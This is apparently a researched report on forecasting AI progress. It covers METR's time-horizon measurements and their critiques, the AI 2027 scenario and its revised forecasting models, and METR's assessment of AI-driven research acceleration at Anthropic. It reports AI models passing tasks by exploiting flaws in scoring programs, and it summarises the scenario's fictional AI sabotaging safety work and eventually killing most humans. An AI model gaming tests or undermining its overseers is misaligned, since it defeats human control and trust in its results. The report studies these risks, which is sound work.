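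The statisticians Nguyen and Fithian found another distortion when they reanalysed results for 26 AIs. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. In the data, difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed that range between GPT-4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so some of the rapid growth in measured horizons in 2024 may come from the scale rather than from improvement in the models.

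The flat stretch can't explain the growth that followed. The top horizon rose from one hour in February 2025 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every 100 days. Even the bottom of the range for Opus 4.6 implies a doubling about every 150 days, so growth does seem to be faster than it was before 2024.

The trend may still be bending upward, or it may have changed once to a faster rate. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date, but that comparison predates most of the recent acceleration. A single change is at least as plausible as a continuing bend, because developers have greatly expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This method works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding, and the extra growth may fade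 once developers can no longer increase spending on it so quickly. A few years of data aren't enough to distinguish the two possibilities, so forecasts that depend on a continuing bend deserve less confidence than those that extend the recent rate by a year or two.

### Tidy tasks and real work

Unlike most jobs, METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. Kwa and colleagues rated all but the shortest tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether a task requires coordinating with others in real time or uses a resource that can run out. The average score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

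Each extra point lowered the success rate by about eight percentage points, after adjusting for task length. If this pattern held beyond the tasks they tested, a model with a 50% chance of success on an average task would have almost no chance on a research paper that takes just as long. The relationship probably doesn't stay that simple, but it shows that a time horizon of several hours implies little about whether a model can do several hours of research.

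Kwa and colleagues reply that AI was improving just as fast on messy tasks. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates had risen by about 40 percentage points since the start of 2023 in both the messier and the tidier half. METR later found similar exponential trends in fields other than software, though they started from very different levels. If the growth rates match, messy work would delay automation but not prevent it. A field where AI's horizon is 100 times shorter would then be 6.6 doublings behind, or a little over two years at 129 days per doubling.

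In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam (2026) argues that the delay is getting longer. He compares METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about how their own staff use AI. METR had not measured the newest models, so Naam estimated their horizons from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This gave the leading model an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

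Those ratios exaggerate the problem because they compare the best model from any company with the models that OpenAI and Google use. When Naam compared estimates for the same models, the gaps were 33-fold and 41-fold. Naam also lists readers' objections that the index is a poor basis for the conversion, that Anthropic may simply be far ahead, and that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible.

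METR actually measured 3.1 hours for Mythos, about 15 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This gap might come mostly from who was timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real problems from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. METR bases its horizons on people new to the material. If OpenAI bases its figure on staff who already know the material, the two figures could reflect nearly the same ability.

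Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the trend predicted. A constant difference between newcomers and experienced staff would not explain this slowdown. The data cover only four months at one company, but if the slower growth continues, forecasts of automated research that rely on METR's tasks will be too early.

In its November tests, METR also found that AI is weaker at tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its researchers found none of the resulting tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the results. Choosing what to test is a large part of AI research, so this weakness affects how soon AI could do such research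 alone.

### How good the human times are

Every time horizon depends on how long the tasks take humans, and many of those times are estimates. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR had no valid human measurement for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. These estimates are most common among the longest tasks, which matter most for the newest models.

In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts at tasks that take a minute or more, and METR excludes the failed attempts when it calculates a task's length. This probably makes hard tasks look shorter than they are, because the people who finish tend to be quicker.

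*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend with these problems included. Counting the failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If the human times were consistently too long or too short by as much as two testers typically differ, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. At 129 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 moves a projected date by about five months, so inaccurate human times matter less to forecasts than the choice of target.

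METR may have given the harder tasks to more skilled testers, which would bias the estimated doubling time. The times recorded for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and horizons would be growing faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

An AI can also pass a task without really doing it, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Metavert reports that METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of those runs illegitimate. METR rescores the cases it catches, but any it misses inflate the horizons of the newest models.

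### Whether a long enough horizon would be AGI

METR warns that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every job with an eight-hour day. Its tasks cover only a few fields, suit someone new to the work, and leave out most of the interaction with other people that jobs involve. An AI with a 2,000-hour horizon could likewise complete a year-long software project and still fall short of most definitions of AGI, because it couldn't run a school or negotiate a contract.

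Within software, though, a fairly short horizon might be enough. Cotra points out that a one-hour job such as fixing a failing test can hardly be divided among several people, since each step depends on the one before. A month-long project can be divided, and one that takes several years of work almost always is. If most long projects are bundles of shorter ones, AI that could consistently finish 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size. Some copies of the AI would plan and assign the work, and others would do it.

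The 80% horizon would take 4.7 doublings to grow from 3.1 hours to 80 hours. At 129 days per doubling, it would get there around the end of 2027, about nine months before the projected date for a one-year horizon at only 50% reliability.

Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely. People on a large project benefit from an unwritten understanding of the whole, and dividing a six-month project into parts that workers could do without it might itself take two months. But AI is cheap and patient enough to keep far more detailed records than people do, so she thinks the approach might still work surprisingly well for a wide range of software projects. In March 2026 she was unsure how far it would go over the following months.

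METR's definition of a task already excludes work that splits easily, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. If nearly all long work can be split to some degree, there may be few year-long tasks left to measure, apart from something like a mathematician's year of struggling with one conjecture. One of Cotra's colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a task takes a large team instead of one person. Many long software projects would then count as only a few weeks long, and a forecaster who had set the target at a working year would have to choose a new target.

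## The AI 2027 scenario and its forecasting model

Forecasting AGI from METR's trend requires guessing how long a time horizon is long enough and what happens after AI reaches it. The AI Futures Project made both guesses in spring 2025 and presented the result as a story. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes AI advancing from clumsy assistants in mid-2025 to superintelligence around the end of 2027. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

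The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, used to work at OpenAI and wrote a shorter scenario in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. He correctly predicted US limits on chip exports, training runs costing $100 million and models that reason in writing before they answer. Astral Codex Ten, the blog of co-author Scott Alexander, also lists some misses. For example, Kokotajlo expected the export limits in 2024, but they came in 2022, and the rise in AI-generated propaganda he expected did not happen. This is a good record for a five-year forecast, but the 2021 scenario stopped at 2026, before the point where AI takes over AI research.

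### How the team wrote it

Eli Lifland wrote a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. The team wrote about the period up to mid-2025, then the next period, and so on until they reached an ending. They then scrapped that version and started again. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they weren't aiming for any particular ending.

AI 2027 drew on extrapolated trends, comments from more than 100 people, and about 25 tabletop exercises. In these exercises, a kind of wargame, players take the parts of governments, companies and AI systems. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more readable.

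Only some of the published forecasts shaped the scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, Lifland says the team made its compute forecasts early and put them straight into the scenario. The forecast of when AI would automate coding came late and mainly explained a date the team had already chosen. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the writing began and had moved to 2028 by publication, but 2027 was still his mode, and changing the scenario's dates would have taken a lot of work. Alexander's median was later, and he suggested reading the scenario as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario".

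### The story and its two endings

A fictional American company called OpenBrain builds AI that is especially good at AI research. By early 2026, this AI makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 1.5 times as fast as it would be with human researchers alone. In early 2027, AI is close to automating all coding, and China steals the leading model. AI then improves itself from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year.

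Researchers at OpenBrain find signs that the AI has goals of its own and may be sabotaging their safety work. An employee leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and company leaders votes on whether to slow down.

In the "race" ending, they carry on. The AI designs successors that share its goals, people hand over more and more decisions to it, and robots build factories that build more robots. In 2030, when it no longer needs people, it kills almost all of them with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer way of building AI, and it works. The United States keeps control of its systems. Even then, Alexander writes, power probably ends up with at most a few dozen technology executives and government officials.

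The team considered the race ending more likely. Lifland says they added the other ending partly to show what success might require and partly because a single ending would have made them look more certain than they were.

### What detail adds and what it costs

Scenario writers have to explain things that a forecast of a date leaves out, such as how a government would find out what a company has built and what it would do next. Sometimes they discover that they can't. Lifland's team tried for some time to write an ending in which a long slowdown gives researchers enough time to make AI safe, but they couldn't find one with believable geopolitics. Their hopeful ending therefore relies on a delay of a few months and some luck. Estimating a probability distribution over dates would not have led them to this useful discovery.

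Kokotajlo and colleagues compare writing the scenario to the US military's wargames about Taiwan, which are useful even though no real war would unfold as they do. A detailed scenario also gives other people specific claims to dispute and later check.

The cost is that every added detail makes the whole story less likely. Suppose a reader gives a 30% chance that AI takes over AI research in 2027. If that happens, the reader sees a 50% chance that China has stolen the leading model, then a 40% chance that the Americans race on, and then a 15% chance that the AI has the particular goals in the story. The chance of all four is

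0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.009

or slightly less than 1%. The first three numbers are invented, but Lifland recalls that the team gave the AI's goals perhaps 10% or 20%. The low total is no argument against the first step, which keeps its 30% chance even if every later detail is wrong. But detail also makes a story feel more real, as Lifland says when explaining why the team chose this format, so readers may well find the full version more believable than its bare outline.

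Writers can't avoid the problem by choosing the most likely event at every step. Lifland gives the example of a 3% chance each month that something extraordinary happens. The best guess for any one month is that nothing extraordinary will happen, but the chance of going three years without such an event is 0.97³⁶, or about 33%. A story built from the best monthly guesses would therefore probably be too uneventful. Lifland thinks AI 2027 may have had too few surprises, although critics could have called any added surprise far-fetched.

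### The original model and its strongest critic

Alongside the story, the team published a model that forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of the model's two versions extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from a starting point of 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months. It gave 45% weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before.

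titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, went through the code. A computational physicist by profession, titotal pointed out that the doublings on this curve add up to 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months, however many of them there are. The time horizon therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at 15 minutes or at a billionth of a second. When a Reddit user ran the model from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035.

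When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that help from AI had made AI research 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, well above the 3% to 30% that one of the forecasters had estimated. A graph that the team had shared as its prediction did not come from the model. In addition, titotal drew six curves through METR's data, with a plausible argument for each, and the resulting forecasts for a superhuman coder ranged from less than a year away to never.

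thezvi, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, reports general agreement that this was high-quality criticism. Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for it, but at first didn't expect it to change their median much. Lifland later amended that reply to say that it might.

The full answer came that December in *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025), which says the model fit the past poorly because of a bug in how it estimated AI's effect on the speed of research. The model started with research going 1.1 times as fast as it would without AI and ended at 8.5 times. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of those two numbers, about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the gains above 1, which are 0.1 and 7.5, and then add the 1 back, which gives about 1.9.

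Fixing this bug alone moved the median nine months later. After the team made all the corrections prompted by titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, along with a few of its own, the median under Lifland's assumptions moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. A model whose results changed this much under inspection was not ready to support a specific year, although 30% is still a large chance for something so consequential.

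Lifland and Kokotajlo still defend the curve itself. They say that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because it depends on how capable AI already is. This answers the nanosecond example only if extending the horizon gets easier as tasks get longer. Lifland thinks it does, because a four-month project differs from a one-month project mainly in planning and correcting mistakes, and those skills carry over. titotal expects the opposite for language models, because they have far more examples of short tasks than long ones to learn from. Neither had much data on tasks that take months.

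They also disagree about how such a model should be used. titotal objects to people basing life decisions on it. Lifland replies that a person deciding whether to go to law school can't avoid the question, because ignoring AGI means assuming it is far away. That seems right, but it supports making some estimate, and titotal's six curves show how little the data narrowed that estimate. Lifland and Kokotajlo liked that part of the critique and said it would have fit on their own blog.

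### The three stages of the AI Futures Model

By the end of December 2025 the team had replaced the model with a new one, which follows a leading company through three stages.

The first stage ends with the Automated Coder. The forecaster chooses the time horizon such a system would need, and the model extends METR's trend to estimate the effective compute needed to reach it. The date depends on how fast effective compute grows. Shortages of chips, energy or investment could slow it, while AI that helps with research could speed it up. The model runs many simulations with different inputs to produce a range of dates.

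In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches that of the best human researcher. Automated coding alone speeds up research by a limited amount, because experiments still take time to run. If researchers spent half their time coding and half waiting for experiments, even instant coding would only double their speed. Better taste increases the value of each experiment. Lifland estimated in 2025 that a top researcher gets 3.7 times as much value from an experiment as a typical one.

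In the model's third stage, AI does all the research. Better AI chooses better experiments, which lead to better AI, but good ideas also become harder to find. If AI's skill at choosing experiments, or research taste, improves fast enough to outweigh this, each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last.

Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each later doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, as in the original model, five doublings take about 17 months. If each takes 20% longer, which is the new model's middle estimate for improvements in taste alone, five doublings take about 45 months. In 38% of simulations, the doublings get shorter. Growing compute speeds up every case, so outcomes range from a takeoff lasting months to one that stalls until the company has more hardware.

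The AI Futures Project says that data support only some of the inputs and the rest are guesses. Some of those guesses greatly affect the forecast. For example, Kokotajlo assumed that the time horizon trend bends upward. If he had assumed a straight line and changed nothing else, his date for the Automated Coder would have moved five years later, to 2034.

The forecasters also adjust the model's output. Lifland moved his median from late 2030 to mid-2032, mostly to allow for undiscovered mistakes and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment to the first model's output and was glad he had. Kokotajlo felt the new model's dates were too late but didn't trust that feeling, so he kept the median and widened the range on both sides.

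### Why the coding date moved

The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one. The five-year difference is between the old model's date of January 2027 and the new model's date of December 2031, using Lifland's inputs and a trend that bends upward in both models.

| Change to the model | Approximate effect |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before coding is fully automated | 2 years later |
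| New estimates, mainly for time horizons | 1 year later |
| Slower growth in compute and staff | 1 year later |
| Counting the compute that experiments need | 1 year later |

Most of the five-year shift came from corrections to the model. Disappointing progress on 80% time horizons in 2025 accounts for only about 0.6 years of it. Lifland's own forecast moved less than the model's because he had never fully believed the old model. In April 2025, his median for a superhuman coder was already 2030.

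### How newspapers overstated the delay

In January 2026 several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* said he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom".

The AI Futures Project found two errors in this kind of coverage. Journalists had compared 2027, the earlier modal year, with a new result based on median inputs. They had also attributed that result to Kokotajlo, although the project's website showed Lifland's inputs by default. Comparing the scenario's March 2027 date for a superhuman coder with the new model's date of December 2031 suggests a delay of almost five years. But Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030.

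The delay was real, but about half as long as that comparison suggests. The Independent quoted Kokotajlo as saying that "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". The team deserves some of the blame for the misunderstanding, since it put 2027 in the title and, as it admits, didn't display its old medians or its new mode very prominently. It has since added a note to the scenario and changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

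### The revisions of 2026

The forecasts soon moved earlier again. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The AI Futures Project cited METR's new measurements as one reason. Kokotajlo now thought time horizons were doubling every four months instead of every five and a half.

He also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at his new rate, so a large part of the revision came from his changed impression of what a time horizon means.

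Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, tried to reduce this dependence. Their preferred replacement for the time horizon is coding uplift, or how many times faster a company's engineers work with AI than without it. Uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

waiting time = doubling time × log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

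Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the target at 20. The gain, which is the uplift minus 1, has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the uplift would reach the target in May 2028. The table shows how that date changes when one of these inputs changes.

| Input changed | Wait | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
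| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
| Target of 32 | 25 months | September 2028 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 months | November 2027 |
| Present uplift of 1.2 | 33 months | May 2029 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 months | September 2027 |

The target now matters much less than it did with time horizons. But the forecast depends on how much AI is helping today, and the evidence on that is poor. Anthropic's staff estimated an uplift of about 4 in an April survey. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Switching between these figures moves the forecast date by 20 months.

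The second new anchor is revenue. As the leading company's models have improved, its revenue has risen about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The team extends this relationship and guesses how much the company would be earning when it first has an Automated Coder. They acknowledge that revenue also depends on factors such as profit margins and how much of its compute the company uses to serve customers.

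Each forecaster decides how much weight to give the three anchors. Kokotajlo's three anchors gave nearly the same date, which he took as a reason to be slightly more confident. Their agreement is only weak evidence, because he chose the inputs for all three and the same model turns each of them into a date. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the team may have unconsciously favoured its existing views, and that Lifland saw results from the simple formula before choosing his inputs for uplift.

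| Forecaster | Median, December 2025 | Median, April 2026 | Median, August 2026 | 10th to 90th percentile, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | late 2029 | mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Halstead | none | none | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |
| Lifland | mid-2032 | mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |

These dates for the Automated Coder assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. Kokotajlo and Lifland use the same model and mostly the same evidence, yet in August their medians were still more than two years apart and their 90th percentiles were 40 years apart. When a reader pointed out that their forecasts for the later milestone of Top-Expert-Dominating AI weren't converging either, Lifland agreed that this was somewhat concerning.

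### Grading the story

The scenario gave the team another way to forecast, by measuring how fast events were moving compared with the story and adjusting its dates to match. They first did this in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026).

Each measurable prediction was given a pace, where 100% means progress as fast as in the story and 50% means half as fast. In the story, the leading company is worth $500 billion by June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI was worth that much in October, six months after publication, which is about a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue was slightly ahead of the story, at about $20 billion a year compared with a predicted $18 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, AI's score in the story rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%.

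The overall grade depended on how the team averaged the predictions. Because seven of the 15 were about compute, the team grouped the predictions into categories so that compute wouldn't dominate. Averaging the categories gave between 58% and 66%, and the team reported about 65%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%. Grouping them was sensible, but the grade is best read as a rough range.

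The measured growth of METR's time horizon looked on pace or slow depending on the baseline. It had grown at 104% of the pace of a typical simulation that matched the AI 2027 scenario, but at only 66% of the pace in the faulty graph that the team had published.

In August the team put the overall pace at 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them. They had dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, including the poor one for SWE-bench, and the late-2025 compute predictions, most of which had been on pace. The two grades therefore measure slightly different things, and some of the apparent acceleration may come from the change in which predictions were graded.

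The team converts a pace into a date by dividing the scenario's elapsed time by that pace. An event set in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 28 months at 75% of the scenario's pace and happen in August 2027. At 60%, it would take 35 months and happen in March 2028. The team's own estimates for the Automated Coder are close to these dates, at mid-2027 and early 2028.

The team graded the story's descriptions separately. Its account of 2025, with coding agents changing how programmers work while personal assistants struggle to find users, was broadly right. The section on mid-2026 was less accurate. In the story, China has by then merged its AI companies into one national effort, and OpenBrain can keep out major criminal hacking groups. As far as the team could tell, neither was true in reality. The leading American companies were also within about two months of each other,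 while the story has OpenBrain three to nine months ahead. The least accurate numerical prediction was for public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey the team had chosen.

AI 2027's authors grade their own predictions, but they publish the predictions and results for others to check. A bigger limitation is that the predictions graded so far mostly continue trends already visible in early 2025. Nobody can grade the scenario's boldest prediction, that AI would go from automated coding to superintelligence in about a year, until an Automated Coder exists.

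### A scenario that recommends a course

AI 2027 was meant to be accurate, and Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that it was not a recommendation. Their next scenario, AI 2040, published in July 2026, recommends delaying superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the six authors don't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether. They want to slow research down, make AI companies more open about their work, and spread power among more companies and countries. Axios also reports that Vice President JD Vance read AI 2027.

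The year 2040 is therefore a goal. A newspaper that compared the two titles and reported a 13-year delay would be repeating the mistake of January 2026 in a worse form. Kokotajlo's median forecast of November 2027 for the Automated Coder assumes that nobody slows down, while AI 2040 describes what he would like governments and companies to do in response. The team now uses the forecasting model for both the forecast and the proposals. Since August the model has simulated the leading company's training runs, so the team can estimate how much a limit on compute would delay each milestone.

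Whether AI 2040 is a good plan depends on whether governments could carry out each step and whether the delay would make superintelligence safer. Measuring the pace of events would do little to answer these questions. The team's experience suggests starting with international politics, because that was where its attempts to write a longer slowdown for AI 2027 failed.

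## METR's study of AI research at Anthropic and the forecasts for 2027

Any forecast in which AI speeds up AI research needs an estimate of how large the speedup already is. Until autumn 2026, people outside the AI companies had to infer it from staff surveys and public benchmark scores. The testing organisation METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. Five days after the report came out, the AI Futures Project predicted that AI able to take over AI research would probably arrive in 2027.

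### What METR saw and what Anthropic removed

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with a combined effort equal to about two and a half full-time people, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and how staff used AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz adds in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that they also saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that they did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

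Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, but METR could disclose that material had been redacted and say whether a finding depended on it. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up its competitors. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. METR admits that the public has to rely on METR's judgment more than would be ideal.

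There are some reasons to be cautious about that judgment. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. Halfway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between safety and capabilities. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Rapid progress might attract investors, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also called for the whole industry to slow down, so it's hard to say which result the company would have preferred. The team also doesn't seem to have been unanimous, since Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that "most" of the METR staff involved judged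 the doubling likely.

### How the capabilities index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, using the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. Each model gets a capability *C*. Each benchmark gets a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*, which is how sharply scores on it rise with capability. Epoch AI chooses the values that bring this formula as close as possible to the actual results:

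expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The index can compare two models tested on different benchmarks, as long as other models were tested on both and so link the results.

The points on this scale have no natural unit. dprkay (2026) notes in *dprkay's Shortform* that a steady rise in the index corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon. If that relationship held exactly, an index rising twice as fast would mean a time horizon doubling twice as often, say every three and a half months instead of every seven.

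Anthropic has its own version, called AECI, which it can also apply to unreleased models. Most of the tests in AECI have clear goals and easily verified answers. METR's main finding is therefore about "well-specified tasks", and METR says the link to broader real-world ability is uncertain.

### How much faster Anthropic is improving its models

AECI rose by about 15 points a year from March 2024 to October 2025 and has risen by about 29 points a year since then, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. METR puts the ratio of the two rates at 1.9, so Anthropic now makes about as much progress in one year as it made in two at the old rate.

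| Analysis | Pace relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| A one-off jump plus a steeper trend | about 1.6 to 1.7 |

The 95% interval covers the noise in the data if METR's method is right. The second row shows how the result changes when METR changes the method, for example in how it estimates the difficulty of the tests. At the low end, Anthropic would hardly have sped up. METR's overall view partly allows for this, since METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

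METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, which would probably make 1.9 too high. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own trend could be the better guide. The data in the public report are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

The last row comes from dprkay, who redrew METR's graph with the help of an AI model. The public models alone could suggest that Anthropic's progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued as before. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule this out, and dprkay agrees that a jump alone doesn't fit, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. The difference matters for forecasts because a jump adds to progress only once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to it. dprkay guesses that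 the pace really is about double now, but was closer to 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026.

### How much of the speedup AI causes

METR guesses that AI causes most of the current acceleration, "perhaps" about 80%, but calls this estimate substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, but the evidence for this is redacted.

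Anthropic's researchers gave different explanations. METR quotes 11 of them, and dprkay counts two who mention hiring. A third researcher prefers a "non-AI factor" as the explanation, which Anthropic redacted.

The forum commenter popst quotes Epoch AI's finding that growth in its index also nearly doubled in 2024, at least 18 months before AI coding tools could help researchers much. popst suspects that the companies are expanding expensive new methods from a very low starting point, which would produce a temporary acceleration. METR's comparison period starts in March 2024, so its baseline already includes most of the 2024 speedup. Still, that speedup shows that a doubling of the index's growth is weak evidence that AI is the cause. The 80% therefore depends mostly on interviews and data that outsiders can't see.

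AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". In a separate evaluation based on observations from September, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year.

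### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company manages the risks of its own models, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the threshold has two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI was contributing much, and it must be plausible that the cause is AI automating the research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

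In August Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. It gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also called a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

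By November, the documents for Anthropic's share sale said that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study and hasn't seen the unredacted version, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Her reading is reasonable, though the estimate of 1.9 is slightly below the threshold of 2 and the interval extends well to both sides. The answer also depends on the baseline, because the policy specifies a comparison with the fastest sustained rate of progress, and METR warns that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.

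### From a doubling to a 1.7-fold speedup

The AI Futures Project's model uses only the part of the acceleration that AI causes. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate from METR's report that progress is 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI.

There are two ways to take 80% of a doubling. The simpler is to take 80% of the extra progress, which gives 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8. Dividing the doubling on a logarithmic scale makes more sense, because speedups from different causes multiply. This gives 2^0.8, or about 1.74, for AI and 2^0.2, or about 1.15, for everything else, which multiply to 2. For a speedup of 1.9 instead of 2, the first method gives 1.72 and the second 1.67. Three of these four results round to 1.7, so the choice of method hardly matters.

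The choice of starting figure matters much more. On the logarithmic scale, the 1.4 for all developers becomes 1.3, and METR's broad range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.2 to 2.4. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. If 1.4 is the better measurement, METR's study should not have surprised him much.

### Why a doubling requires much faster researchers

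Making overall progress 1.7 times as fast is much harder than making employees 1.7 times as productive, because their work is only one of several inputs. Cotra starts with a doubling of the pace of progress and works out how much faster the researchers would have to be to achieve it.

If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast for effective compute to grow twice as fast. For example, if algorithms normally account for 60% of progress, the speedup in algorithmic progress, *s*, must satisfy 0.4 + 0.6 × *s* = 2, so *s* is about 2.7. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

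Algorithmic progress needs both researchers' labor and compute for experiments. In the simple version Cotra uses, progress is proportional to the square root of each. Making progress *s* times as fast without extra compute then takes *s*² times as much labor, so doubling the pace takes four times as much and tripling it takes nine. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Cotra concludes that Anthropic's researchers may now need to be working about ten times as fast as they would without AI. In informal polls, staff reported working about 12 times as fast.

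Cotra asks readers to imagine that each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring ten times as many people would have less effect, because large teams are less efficient.

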